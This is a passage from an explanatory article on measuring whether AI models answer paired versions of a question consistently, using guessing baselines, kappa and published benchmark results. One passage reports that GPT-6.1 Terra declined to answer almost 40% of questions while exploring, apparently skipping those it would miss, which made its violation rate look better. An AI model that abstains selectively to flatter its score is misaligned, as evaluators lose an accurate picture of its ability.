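| Accuracy on primary questions | 54.0% | 54.4% |
| Accuracy on paired questions | 46.0% | 51.1% |

The inconsistency rate changes only a little, but the gap between the two versions shrinks from 8 points to about 3, so much of the apparent difference in difficulty came from a formatting problem.

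A tester who excludes unreadable answers needs to drop the whole pair, because dropping only one answer would leave the two accuracies covering different sets of questions, and the identities would no longer hold. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) does the equivalent for three prompts that ask a model to classify the same document. It first counts unreadable replies as errors, then repeats every comparison without the documents on which any of the three prompts produced an unreadable reply. gpt-oss-20b gave at least one unreadable reply on 9 of 38,377 documents, and Mistral 7B did so on 2,771. Excluding these documents raised Mistral's accuracy by about three points on each prompt, but no comparison between prompts changed direction.

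Excluding refusals can inflate a model's score if it refuses the hard questions. Counting them as wrong gives a response that a man behind a repair stand can't be seen the same mark as a confident wrong answer about him. *Kaleidoscope* (2025), a multilingual exam benchmark, reports the accuracy over all questions, the share of invalid responses, and the accuracy without them. A paired test could similarly report the three outcomes with refusals counted as wrong and with them excluded, along with the number of pairs dropped.

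## How much inconsistency would guessing produce?

Whether an inconsistency rate of 30% is high or low depends on the rate that guessing would produce. If a model picks at random among three options, separately for each version of a question, its two picks have nine equally likely combinations. Both picks are right in one combination, exactly one is right in four, and both are wrong in the other four. A model that only guesses would therefore be inconsistent on 44.4% of pairs on average.

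With k options, the shares are

CC = 1/k²

IC = 2(k − 1)/k²

WW = (k − 1)²/k²

| Options | Single-question accuracy | CC | IC | WW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 11.1% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| 4 | 25% | 6.25% | 37.5% | 56.25% |

These baselines and the others derived below are calculated from assumptions about how a model answers, not from results on real models.

A model that guesses produces fewer inconsistent outcomes as the number of answer options grows, because it more often gets both questions wrong. An inconsistency rate of 40% is therefore below the guessing rate on a yes/no test but above it on a four-option test.

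### Guessers with a favorite answer

Real models don't always guess evenly. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, gave vision models three numbered items and asked for the odd one out. The right answer appeared slightly more often in some positions than in others, so a model that always chose the most common position would score 35% on one task and 39% on another, instead of 33.3%. Several small models chose nearly the same position every time and scored about that well.

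On yes/no questions, a favorite answer can change the three outcomes without changing the accuracy. Suppose a model ignores the image and says "yes" at random 80% of the time, and "yes" is the right answer to half of the questions. Its accuracy is 50% whatever the pairs look like, but its outcomes depend on how the tester built them:

| | CC | IC | WW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-answer pairs | 34% | 32% | 34% |
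| Changed-answer pairs (one "yes", one "no") | 16% | 68% | 16% |

The inconsistency rate more than doubles even though the model's behavior doesn't change. *Do LiDAR Language Models Really Understand Spatio-temporal Relationships?* (2026) uses this reasoning to set reference points for pairs that share a prompt but have opposite answers. If a model says "yes" with probability p regardless of the input, it gets both right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

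Asking more versions of a question makes a model less likely to pass by luck. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which presents a Polish vision-language benchmark, gives credit for a multiple-choice question only if the model is right under every rotation of the options. With k options there are k rotations, so a random guesser passes with probability (1/k)^k, which is 1 in 27 for three options and 1 in 256 for four. A model that always picks the same letter never passes, because the right answer has that letter in only one rotation.

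*Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) puts the chance of guessing right ten times out of ten at one in ten million, which corresponds to five options per question. This assumes that each guess is independent. A model that guessed once and then repeated the same option would get all ten right about one time in five.

### Independent errors at any accuracy

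Most models do better than guessing, so a more useful baseline starts from their measured accuracy. Let p be the accuracy on primary questions and q the accuracy on paired questions. If success on one version said nothing about success on the other, the model would get only the primary question right in p(1 − q) of pairs and only the paired question right in q(1 − p). The independence baseline is the sum:

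IC = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

The table gives the results when the two accuracies are equal. The last column shows the highest rate that each accuracy allows.

| Accuracy on both versions | CC | IC if errors are independent | WW | Highest possible IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9% | 42% | 49% | 60% |
| 40% | 16% | 48% | 36% | 80% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| 60% | 36% | 48% | 16% | 80% |
| 70% | 49% | 42% | 9% | 60% |
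| 80% | 64% | 32% | 4% | 40% |
| 90% | 81% | 18% | 1% | 20% |
| 95% | 90.25% | 9.5% | 0.25% | 10% |

If the model is equally accurate on both versions, the baseline peaks at 50%, when the model answers half the questions in each version correctly. The baseline can be higher if one accuracy is above 50% and the other is below. For example, it is 82% when the accuracies are 90% and 10%.

The meaning of an 18% inconsistency rate therefore depends on the model's accuracy. Unrelated errors would produce exactly that rate in a model with 90% accuracy. In a model with 50% accuracy they would produce a rate of 50%, so a rate of 18% shows that the model usually gets both questions in a pair right or both wrong.

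In the 200-pair example, the accuracies are 54% and 46%. The baseline is 0.54 × 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.46, or 50.3%, and the observed rate is 30%.

### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) put this kind of gap on a standard scale in *Beyond accuracy*. They showed the same pictures to people and to image-recognition networks to see whether two observers made mistakes on the same pictures. Two accurate observers will agree on most pictures by chance alone, so the researchers subtracted the agreement expected if the observers were independent. They called the result error consistency. It applies Cohen's kappa (κ), an older statistic for agreement between two raters, to whether each answer is right or wrong.

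The same calculation works for a paired test if the two versions take the place of the two observers. Observed agreement is the share of pairs with both answers right or both wrong, CC + WW. Expected agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Then

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Since observed agreement is 1 minus the inconsistency rate, and expected agreement is 1 minus the independence baseline, this simplifies to

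κ = 1 − (observed IC / independence baseline)

For the 200 pairs, κ = 1 − 30/50.3, or about 0.40, so the model is inconsistent about 40% less often than it would be if its errors on the two versions were unrelated. A κ of 1 means the model is never inconsistent, and 0 means it is as inconsistent as that baseline.

One experiment by Geirhos and colleagues used pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The average κ was 0.331 between pairs of people, but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network.

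Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, offer another way to interpret κ. Suppose a second observer copies the first one's result, right or wrong, on some share of trials and otherwise succeeds or fails independently. If the two are equally accurate, κ is the share copied. A model would therefore have a κ of 0.40 if its result carried over from one version to the other in 40% of pairs and was independent in the rest. Other mechanisms can produce the same value.

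#### The limits of kappa

Kappa (κ) can't reach 1 unless the two accuracies are equal, because the inconsistency rate is at least the difference between them. In the example, the 8-point difference caps κ at 0.84. GPT-4o's difference of nearly 29 points in Tan and colleagues' cultural test caps κ at about 0.26. A low κ may therefore come mainly from one version being harder than the other.

The lower limit of κ also depends on accuracy. With both accuracies at 50%, κ can fall to −1, but with both at 90% it can't go below −0.11. If both are 100%, κ is undefined because there are no errors to compare. Klein and colleagues prove that κ is always zero if only one is 100%.

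They also found that 95% confidence intervals for κ can still be about 0.2 wide with 400 trials, and they recommend at least 1,000. With 200 pairs, the interval for the example is roughly 0.28 to 0.53.

Researchers often label values of κ with words such as "fair" (above 0.21), "moderate" (above 0.41) and "substantial" (above 0.61). Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, points out that this scale comes from behavioral research with human raters and has no special authority in AI evaluation. The example's κ of 0.40 would be "fair" on this scale, but the interval around it extends well into "moderate".

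#### What a negative value means

A negative κ means that a model is inconsistent, passing one version of a pair and failing the other, more often than it would be if its errors were independent. Geirhos and colleagues interpret negative values between two observers as a sign of inverse strategies, but negative values in a paired test have a simpler explanation.

A model that always says "yes" is inconsistent on every changed-answer pair where one correct answer is "yes" and the other is "no". If the "yes" question is the primary one in half of these pairs, both accuracies are 50%, the baseline is 50%, and κ is −1. If the tester always lists the "yes" question as the primary one, the same answers give accuracies of 100% and 0%, a baseline of 100%, and a κ of zero.

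Using the average accuracy a for both versions avoids this problem. The baseline becomes 2a(1 − a), which is 50% in either arrangement, so κ is −1 in both. As Caban explains, Cohen's kappa uses a separate distribution for each rater, while the related Fleiss' kappa pools them. Pooling makes sense when the choice of primary question is arbitrary. If one version is harder, pooling lowers κ because the baseline no longer accounts for the difference in difficulty. For the 200 pairs, κ is 0.40 with or without pooling.

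### Knowing some answers and guessing the rest

If a model can answer some of the questions, it is more natural to assume that it always gets certain pairs right and guesses on the others than that its errors are independent. Suppose it always gets a quarter of the pairs right in a three-option test. It gets a third of the remaining 75% of questions right by chance, so its accuracy is 25% + 25%, or 50%.

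Its outcomes are:

- CC: 25% known, plus one ninth of 75%, which is 33.3%.
- IC: four ninths of 75%, which is 33.3%.
- WW: four ninths of 75%, which is 33.3%.

For any share s of known pairs and k options, the formulas are

a = s + (1 − s)/k

CC = s + (1 − s)/k²

IC = 2(1 − s)(k − 1)/k²

WW = (1 − s)(k − 1)²/k²

The second question helps filter out lucky answers. Guesses account for half of this model's right answers to the primary questions, but only a quarter of the pairs with both answers right.

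We can also calculate the known share from accuracy, using s = (ka − 1)/(k − 1). This equals the average score under negative marking, an old way of marking exams in which a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses 1/(k − 1), so guessing earns zero points on average. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) describes this method and applies scoring schemes from education to language models. With 50% accuracy on three options, the score is 50% − 25%, or 25%, which is the share the model knows. But the score equals the known share only if the model either knows the answer or guesses as assumed, and accuracy alone can't confirm that it does.

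The paired outcomes partly test whether a model either knows the answer or guesses. For such a model with accuracy a on questions with k options, the inconsistent share should be IC = 2(1 − a)/k and the both-wrong share WW = (1 − a)(k − 1)/k. With three options, the two shares should be equal at any accuracy. At 80% accuracy, both should be 13.3%, whereas IC would be 32% if the two answers were independent.

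The 200-pair example fits the know-or-guess model fairly well if its questions have three options. The expected count is about 67 pairs for each outcome, and the actual counts are 70, 60 and 70. Sampling error could easily produce differences this large. However, the know-or-guess model does not explain the uneven split within the inconsistent pairs, because guessing should favor neither version.

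For a know-or-guess model with accuracy a on questions with k options, κ is 1 − 1/(ka). With three options, κ is 0.33 at 50% accuracy and 0.63 at 90%. The share of pairs answered from knowledge is 25% and 85% in these two cases, so κ doesn't measure that share.

If a model can always rule out one of three options but has to guess between the other two, its accuracy is 50%, and its paired outcomes are 25% both correct, 50% inconsistent and 25% both wrong. One scheme in *Check The Scoreboard* measures this partial knowledge by asking the model to list the wrong options.

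Answers counted as "known" may also not reflect understanding. *On the Reasoning Capacity of AI Models and How to Quantify It* (2025) fits a statistical model with three sources of answers and attributes 47% of one AI model's behavior to memorization, 26% to reasoning and 27% to guessing. If memorization led to correct answers on both versions of a question, a paired test would count them as knowledge.

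### Positive kappa without understanding

Kappa can be well above zero even if a model has some chance of error on every question, as long as some pairs are easier than others.

Suppose each pair has its own success rate r, the chance that the model gets a version of it right. The rate is the same for both versions, and the model's success on each is an independent draw, like two tosses of the same weighted coin. The chance of exactly one success is 2r(1 − r). If a is the average of r over all pairs and Var is its variance, averaging this chance gives

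IC = 2[a(1 − a) − Var]

With equal accuracies, the independence baseline is 2a(1 − a). Dividing one by the other and subtracting from 1 gives

κ = Var / [a(1 − a)]

Under these assumptions, κ measures only how much the success rates vary across pairs. It is 0 when every pair is equally hard and 1 when the model always succeeds on some pairs and always fails on the rest.

A model can have a positive κ without reliably succeeding on any pair. Suppose it has an 82% chance of answering each version correctly on half the pairs and an 18% chance on the other half. Its average chance of success is 50%, the variance across pairs is about 0.10, and κ is about 0.41. It would get both versions right on roughly 35% of pairs, be inconsistent on 30% and get both wrong on 35%, almost exactly the outcomes in the 200-pair example.

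The model that says "yes" 80% of the time without using the image has a success rate on same-answer pairs of 80% when the right answer is "yes" and 20% when it is "no". The variance of the success rate is 0.09, so κ is 0.36. Because the model never uses the image, this κ is not evidence of stable visual understanding. On changed-answer pairs with the order balanced, the same model has a κ of −0.36. The variance formula doesn't apply to those pairs because their two versions have different success rates.

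Athreya and Malladi derive a more general form of this result for comparisons between models and people. They show that κ is a rescaled covariance between a model's correctness and the share of people who get each item right, so it measures whether the model tends to fail on the items that people fail on. Geirhos and colleagues warn that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient to conclude that two observers use the same strategy. In a paired test, a shortcut that works on the same pairs in both versions will raise κ just as understanding would.

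### Other corrections for chance

Kappa is one of several ways to correct for chance, and the alternatives define chance differently. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) gave ten language models 12 tests of whether they agree with themselves when they write something and then judge it. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, and then has to solve the new question. In another, it gives a correct answer with deliberately faulty reasoning, and then has to say whether the reasoning is faulty.

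Ten of the tests end in a yes/no judgment, one in a choice among four options and one in a choice among five. Mancoridis and Hitzig set the chance rates at 1/2, 1/4 and 1/5, and calculated

corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

The paper corrects for chance agreement because raw agreement depends on the format of the test as well as the model's consistency. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, agreed with itself 77% of the time on the five-option test, which becomes 0.71 after correction. The same 77% on a yes/no test would become 0.54.

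The formula has the same form as κ, but its chance rate comes from uniform guessing instead of a model's measured behavior. A model that said "yes" to every judgment would therefore score a perfect 1 on the yes/no tests, where "yes" always counts as agreement. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that researchers still need to separate this tendency to approve from real consistency.

In a paired test with an answer key, a consistency score corrected against uniform guessing also rises with accuracy. Suppose a model answers three-option questions with 95% accuracy, and its errors on the two versions are unrelated. It is inconsistent on 9.5% of pairs, against 44.4% for a guesser, so its corrected score is 1 − 9.5/44.4 = 0.79, much better than guessing. Its κ is still zero, because it gets both versions of a question wrong no more often than expected by chance given its accuracy.

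Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use a third baseline. They gave language models yes-or-no puzzles about the order of people in a line and reworded them without changing the answer, so "Amy is in front of Bob" might become "Bob is behind Amy". They corrected each model's score for how often two independent answers would match, given how often the model said "yes" overall. This removes the advantage of a favorite answer. A model that guesses "yes" 80% of the time would match itself on 68% of pairs, which is the chance rate, so it would score zero. Qwen3.5-9B gave matching answers on 75.3% of puzzles with eight people, but its corrected score averaged 0.00 across all puzzle sizes.

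Jiang and Zhai's measure is also written as κ, but it differs from error consistency. On puzzles with 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 had an average accuracy of 73.1% and an inconsistency rate of 32.7%. Jiang and Zhai report a κ of 0.30 for these results, while error consistency, calculated using the average accuracy, is only 0.17. Two right answers always match in these puzzles, so higher accuracy alone raises Jiang and Zhai's score, whereas error consistency subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy.

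## How often do models get only one version right?

Published inconsistency rates range from zero to almost 100%, depending on the model, the questions and how the tester built the pairs.

Yeh and colleagues tested three closed models (GPT-4o, Gemini-2.0-Flash and Claude-3.7-Sonnet) and three open ones (Ovis2-34B, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and InternVL2.5-38B), all current in early 2025. They set the temperature to zero, which makes a model give its most probable answer instead of a random draw, so chance variation between runs probably contributed little. On relative distance, GPT-4o was inconsistent on about 70% of pairs and the other five models on about 40%. On relative direction, all six were inconsistent on more than 40%. These figures are rounded, and the underlying data appear only in a bar chart.

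The options in a relative-distance question are the two views and "equal". The table compares the reported rates with three baselines calculated from each model's accuracy. The first assumes independent errors. The other two assume that the model reliably answers some pairs correctly and guesses on the rest, choosing among all three options in one baseline and only between the two views in the other.

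| Model | Accuracy | Reported IC | Independent errors | Guesses among three | Guesses between two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.9% | about 70% | 48.0% | 26.7% | 40.1% |
| Ovis2-34B | 59.9% | about 40% | 48.0% | 26.7% | 40.1% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 58.1% | about 40% | 48.7% | 27.9% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 55.3% | about 40% | 49.4% | 29.8% | 44.7% |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 53.2% | about 40% | 49.8% | 31.2% | 46.8% |
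| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 52.8% | about 40% | 49.8% | 31.5% | 47.2% |

A rate of 40% is only slightly below the 44.4% that blind guessing among three options would give. For the five models at that level, κ is between about 0.17 and 0.20. These models are also more inconsistent than they would be if they could answer some questions and guessed evenly among the options on the rest. The last column fits better. It describes a model that rules out "equal" and picks one of the two views whenever it can't determine the answer, which is sensible if few distances in the benchmark are equal. The fit is loose because there are only about 200 distance pairs, which gives a margin of error of about 7 points either way.

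None of the baselines comes near GPT-4o's 70% inconsistency rate. GPT-4o and Ovis2-34B have the same accuracy, 59.9%, so their inconsistency rates can be compared directly. At that accuracy, Ovis2's 40% rate means that it gets both versions right on about 40% of pairs and both wrong on about 20%. GPT-4o gets both right on about 25% and both wrong on only 5%. Its κ is about −0.46, so it tended to get one version wrong when it got the other right.

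That value is uncertain because the chart may reflect older answers. The April 2025 version of the paper gave GPT-4o's accuracy as 51.2%, and the approximate inconsistency rates stayed the same when the accuracies changed. At 51.2%, the baseline is 50% and κ is −0.40. With either accuracy, the inconsistency rate is much too high to result from guessing or independent errors.

At least two kinds of error could lead GPT-4o to get only one version right. If it treated "farther" as "closer", it would do well on one wording and badly on the other. Accuracies of 90% and 20%, for example, would mean that at least 70% of pairs were inconsistent. If it favored one view regardless of the wording, it would be about equally accurate on both. The published results combine the two versions into one accuracy per task, so they can't be used to tell these errors apart.

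Guessing explains the inconsistency rates above 40% on relative direction. The six models answered only 38% to 48% of those questions correctly, and random guessing would get 33% right. The usual correction for guessing puts the share they answered without guessing at roughly 7% to 22%. Yeh and colleagues interpret a high inconsistency rate as a sign of "brittle success, not genuine multi-view understanding", but a model that mostly guesses will be inconsistent on about 40% of pairs whether or not its few real successes are brittle.

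The human inconsistency rate is unknown because the 250 questions that people answered did not include both halves of any pair. If people were equally accurate on the paired versions, their inconsistency rate could be at most twice their error rate. They got 95.7% of the distance questions right, so they would be inconsistent on at most 9% of those pairs, far below the rate for any of the models. They got 79.5% of the direction questions right, which would allow a rate of up to 41%. People seem unlikely to be that inconsistent about directions, but the human test doesn't rule it out.

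### When left becomes right

Direction questions with only two objects are much easier. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) uses two kinds of mirrored pair. One reverses the roles in the question, so that asking where the cup is relative to the plate becomes asking where the plate is relative to the cup. The other keeps the question the same and swaps the objects' positions. On synthetic scenes, five vision-language models got every original question and every pair right, so their inconsistency rate was zero.

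On a second benchmark, What'sUp, the older open model LLaVA-1.6-Mistral answered 88.85% of the original questions correctly. It got both versions right in 81.03% of the role-reversed pairs and 78.31% of the position-swapped pairs. It therefore answered the original question correctly but the changed version incorrectly in 7.8% of role-reversed pairs and 10.5% of position-swapped pairs.

The full inconsistency rate also includes pairs where the model gets only the second version right. If the second version was as easy as the first, the totals are about 16% for role reversal and 21% for position swaps. Both are close to the 20% that independent errors would give at the model's accuracy, so a correct answer to one version does little to predict a correct answer to the other.

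The language models inside two other LLaVA systems were at the opposite extreme. They received written descriptions of the synthetic scenes instead of pictures, and nearly always answered "left" or "above". They scored 50% on the original questions and 0% on both kinds of pair. A model that always gives the same direction is right on exactly one version of every mirrored pair, so their inconsistency rate must have been close to 100%.

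Current models still give contradictory answers about directions from an imagined position. *Seeking in Space* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on ActSpace-Bench, a benchmark built from photographs of 72 real indoor scenes. A model starts at one photograph and chooses where to move for up to 40 steps. It can see only the starting photograph and the eight most recent ones. When it stops or runs out of steps, it answers several questions about the room.

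Some of these questions form mirrored pairs. For example, one might ask where the refrigerator is for someone standing at the stool and facing the oven, and the other might swap the stool and the oven. If the first answer is "front-left", the second should be "front-right". Liu and colleagues count a violation whenever a model's two answers are not mirror images, and leave out pairs in which the model declined to answer either question. They ran the test once with the model exploring by itself and once giving it the photographs from the shortest route that reveals everything it needs.

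| Model | Violations when exploring | Violations on the ideal route |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 10.3% | 13.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15.1% | 3.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.4% | 1.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 23.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 30.6% | 18.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 36.7% | 26.4% |

Violations include every inconsistent pair and also pairs of wrong answers that don't mirror each other, so the figures in the table are upper limits on the inconsistency rate. The right baseline is 75%, the violation rate for random guessing among four directions.

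All six models do much better than chance, but there are only 53 mirrored pairs. Opus's 15.1% is 8 pairs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 27%, so the ranking of the models when exploring is rather uncertain. The ideal-route figures range from 1 pair (GPT-6.1 Sol) to 14 pairs (Claude Haiku), a difference too large for sampling error to explain.

GPT-6.1 Terra is the only one of the six with more violations on the ideal route than when exploring. This is most likely because Terra, when exploring, skipped the pairs that it would have got wrong, and probably not because better photographs confused it. It declined to answer almost 40% of all answerable questions in the benchmark when exploring. Its 10.3% violation rate there can only be 3 out of 29 pairs or 4 out of 39, because no other fraction with a denominator of 53 or less rounds to that figure. On the ideal route it had 7 violations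 in all 53 pairs.

Unlike in a standard paired test, the models answered all the questions from one exploration in a single reply, so they could see both halves of a mirrored pair and make the answers fit. Asking the questions in separate conversations might well produce more violations. On another set of linked questions, which asked for two distances in meters and then which was greater, the six models' violation rate was at most 2.9%. The single reply may help explain this too, since a model that had just written down both distances only had to compare them.

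Opus's results can be examined more closely because it answered every answerable question when exploring. It got 72% of the questions about imagined viewpoints right. If its errors were independent, 40% of pairs would be inconsistent at that accuracy. The actual rate is at most 15.1%, which gives a κ of at least 0.6. About two-thirds of these questions are in the mirrored pairs. If those are about as hard as the rest, then in at least 13% of pairs Opus gave two wrong answers that were perfect mirror images of each other, which the violation rate counts as successes.

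Liu and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is a symptom of error and not a separate kind of failure, and they note that no pair was inconsistent when both answers were right. But the right answers to a pair are mirror images, so two right answers are consistent by definition for any model, and this result is no evidence for their conclusion.

Several small models did worse than chance. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, violated 91.1% of the mirrored pairs when exploring and 55.8% on the ideal route. VST-7B-RL, a model trained for spatial tasks, violated more than 92% in both settings. Left in one question has to become right in the other, so repeating a direction always produces a violation. Rates this high therefore suggest that the models often failed to account for the change of viewpoint.

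### When a tiny change reverses the answer

The highest rates on current models come from *DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026), which pairs nearly identical pictures that have opposite answers. It uses a physics simulator to draw chain reactions of balls, ramps, seesaws and dominoes, with labeled people in the way. The model sees a still picture and has to predict who dies when person A pushes the first ball. The two scenes in each of the 427 pairs differ in one measurement by a small step on the visible grid, which changes the outcome for exactly one person.

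In one pair, a ball drops into a bucket at one end of a seesaw with spikes hanging over person C. If the counterweight on the other arm is 1.25 squares wide, the ball outweighs it and the spikes kill C. If it is 1.5 squares wide, the seesaw doesn't move and C survives. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the reverse in both scenes, so this pair would count as both wrong for C.

Frontier models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were right about the deciding person in at most 75% of scenes. Tossing a coin would score 50%, as would giving the same answer to both scenes of a pair. The frontier models predicted every person's fate correctly in both scenes in at most 40% of pairs. On the full benchmark, four Claude models, including Opus 5.5, were right about the deciding person in 57% to 61% of scenes and got at most 16% of pairs entirely right.

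The closed models gave the same answer to both scenes in 37% to 76% of pairs. These pairs are all inconsistent because the deciding person's fate differs between the scenes.

The upper end of that range is well above the 50% that guessing or independent errors could produce at most when the two scenes are equally hard. A model that is inconsistent on 76% of pairs must have an accuracy between 38% and 62% and a κ of about −0.5 or lower, which means it is repeating its answer across the two scenes rather than guessing. The lower end is harder to interpret. For a model with 75% accuracy, independent errors would give a rate of 37.5%, so a rate of 37% would mean a κ of about zero.

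These rates don't apply to ordinary questions about pictures, because Ferrara searched for scenes on either side of a tipping point, where a quarter of a grid square can matter. The models also did much better on the same pictures when the prompt supplied the deciding calculation and the quantities it needed, some of which aren't visible in a still picture. The frontier models then got 80% to 92% of the deciding fates right. The inconsistency rate can be at most 40% at 80% accuracy and at most 16% at 92%.

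### More than two versions

The baselines for pairs don't apply to tests with larger groups of questions. In HallusionBench, an early example, Guan and colleagues scored all the yes/no questions about an image together. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are of historical interest.

| | Single-question accuracy | All right | Some right | None right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
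| GPT-4V, graded by people | 67.6% | 44.2% | 32.7% | 23.1% |
| GPT-4V, graded by GPT-4 | 65.3% | 39.9% | 38.2% | 22.0% |
| Claude 3 | 56.9% | 28.6% | 49.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen-VL | 39.2% | 6.6% | 50.3% | 43.1% |
| InstructBLIP | 45.3% | 10.1% | 68.5% | 21.4% |
| Random answers | 46.0% | 18.2% | 57.5% | 24.3% |

With three yes/no questions per image, random answers should be partly right on 75% of images. The figure for the benchmark's random run was 57.5%, so many images must have only one or two questions. An image with one question can never be inconsistent. The random run is therefore a better reference point than a formula based on the average number of questions.

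GPT-4V's rate of 32.7% is far below the rate for random answers, as expected given its much higher accuracy. Surprisingly, GPT-4V got everything wrong on almost as many images as the random answers did, despite answering over 20% more of the individual questions correctly. Its errors clustered on particular images.

InstructBLIP was inconsistent on 68.5% of images, 11 percentage points more than random answers with about the same accuracy. It answered "no" too often, and many of the question sets ask whether one thing is longer than, shorter than or equal to another, so answering "no" to all three gets two right and one wrong. Claude 3 and Qwen-VL were both inconsistent on about half of the images, but Claude 3 answered every question correctly on more than four times as many images.

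The first two rows of the table are for the same GPT-4V answers, graded once by people and once by GPT-4. With GPT-4 as the grader, accuracy was 2.3 points lower and the inconsistency rate was 5.5 points, or 19 images, higher. Guan and colleagues call the difference between the graders negligible. That is reasonable for accuracy, where errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, but the inconsistency rate is more sensitive because one changed mark can move an image from "all right" to "some right". Similarly, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy hardly changed, from 47.1% to 46.9%, while its inconsistency rate rose from 42.5% to 45.4%.

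In *Do Multimodal Models Decide Consistently on Equivalent Optical Spectra?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) test models on six versions of each question. The questions are about spectra, which record how much light a material lets through or absorbs at each wavelength. Each spectrum is shown as four tables and two graphs. Three tables give wavelength, in nanometers, micrometers or scientific notation, and the fourth gives photon energy, which rises as wavelength falls. One graph uses wavelength and the other uses energy. A typical question is which of two spectra has its lowest point at the longer wavelength, and the right answer is the same in all six formats.

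The table gives the results for 528 questions about silicon metasurfaces, which are sheets of silicon patterned on a tiny scale. GPT-6 Luna, the weakest of the three OpenAI models on ActSpace-Bench, appears in three configurations. The first uses an interface for choosing among fixed options, and the other two generate an answer, one with some reasoning beforehand and one without. The other two rows show Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, and d3-nano, a version of Qwen3.5-2B trained to make decisions.

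| Model | Same answer in all six formats | All six right | All six wrong | All six right if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, low reasoning | 78% | 78% | 0% | 73% |
| GPT-6 Luna, decision interface | 45% | 36% | 9% | 15% |
| d3-nano | 37% | 25% | 12% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 31% | 27% | 4% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 31% | 16% | 15% | 1% |

Even the best configuration gave conflicting answers to 22% of the questions. The rate would likely be lower in a test with pairs, because here a single deviation among six answers counts as a conflict. Six answers form 15 pairs, and one deviating answer conflicts with the other five. On average, two of the formats therefore conflict on at least a third of that 22%, or about 7% of questions, and on at most 22%. Without reasoning, the same calculation gives a range from 23% to 69%.

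Wang and colleagues argue that measuring agreement adds little to measuring accuracy because agreement mostly follows from accuracy. This holds for Luna with low reasoning. If its errors were independent, its accuracy alone would make all six answers right on 73% of questions, and the actual figure is only 5 points higher. The argument is weaker for the other rows. Luna's decision interface got all six right more than twice as often as independence would predict, and d3-nano about three times as often. They could have done this without understanding any of the spectra, because some questions are easier than others in every format, and several of the models favored whichever spectrum came first, which is right half the time in any format.

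A little reasoning made a bigger difference than the choice of model. It raised GPT-6 Luna's agreement from 31% to 78% on the silicon questions and from 39% to 87% on 140 questions about gold nanoparticles. Luna's accuracy also rose, from 74% to 95% on tables of the silicon data and from 60% to 93% on graphs. An inconsistency rate for Luna therefore means little unless the reasoning setting is reported with it.

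The conflict rate also varied widely by task. With low reasoning, Luna's answers conflicted on 2 of 144 questions about which of three spectra met a specification, 54 of 192 comparisons between two spectra, and 43 of 96 questions that tested whether the model could tell when data needed for an answer were missing.

The gap between a model's accuracies on two formats also gives a minimum inconsistency rate for pairs made from those formats. Changing only how wavelengths were written in the table usually moved accuracy by less than 5 points, so those pairs could have very low inconsistency rates. Switching to photon energy changed accuracy more. On the gold data, Luna without reasoning was 34 points less accurate on energy graphs than on nanometer tables, so it must have been inconsistent on at least 34% of those pairs. With low reasoning, the largest gap was 10 points, between nanometer and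 energy tables of the silicon data.

Wang and colleagues also kept the energy data fixed and asked about photon energy instead of wavelength. Luna with low reasoning improved from 80% to 99% on comparisons between silicon tables, so at least 19% of those pairs were inconsistent. On one task with gold tables, d3-nano, which had answered "shorter" to every wavelength question, improved from 50% to 100%. Because it got every photon energy question right, each wavelength error produced an inconsistent pair, and the inconsistency rate is exactly 50%. Its κ is zero, as it always is when only one version has a perfect score, even though the model could do the task and failed half the wavelength questions because of one change in wording.

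## Why does a model fail one version and not the other?

Most inconsistent pairs are harder to explain than d3-nano's errors on the gold spectra, where only the wording had changed. Suppose a model answers the dining-room question correctly, then fails after the tester swaps the photographs and reshuffles the options. It may have guessed both times, it may favor the first photograph or a particular letter, or it may be unable to match the chairs across the views in one of the two orders. These causes can't be separated using the pair alone, because the photograph order and the option order both changed.

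### Guessing and repeat tests

A repeat test gives the model the same question again. If the model guesses each time, its answers will vary as much on the repeat as on the paired version. If its answers rarely change on the repeat but often change on the paired version, something in the paired version causes the change.

Wang and colleagues repeated their questions about photon-energy tables on October 24, 2026, and compared the answers with those from an earlier run:

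| Model | Answers that changed on repetition |
|---|---|
| d3-nano | 0.4–1.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna, decision interface | 0–1.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna, low reasoning | 4–7% |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 5–19% |

For Luna without reasoning, repetition alone could therefore produce an inconsistency rate of up to 19% on some two-option questions. That is high but well below the minimum of 34% for the same configuration between nanometer tables and energy graphs of the gold data.

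Setting the temperature to zero removes random sampling but not all variation. Guan and colleagues found that GPT-4, their grader, still gave varying verdicts at that setting, so they graded everything three times and averaged the scores. They don't report how often the verdicts changed.

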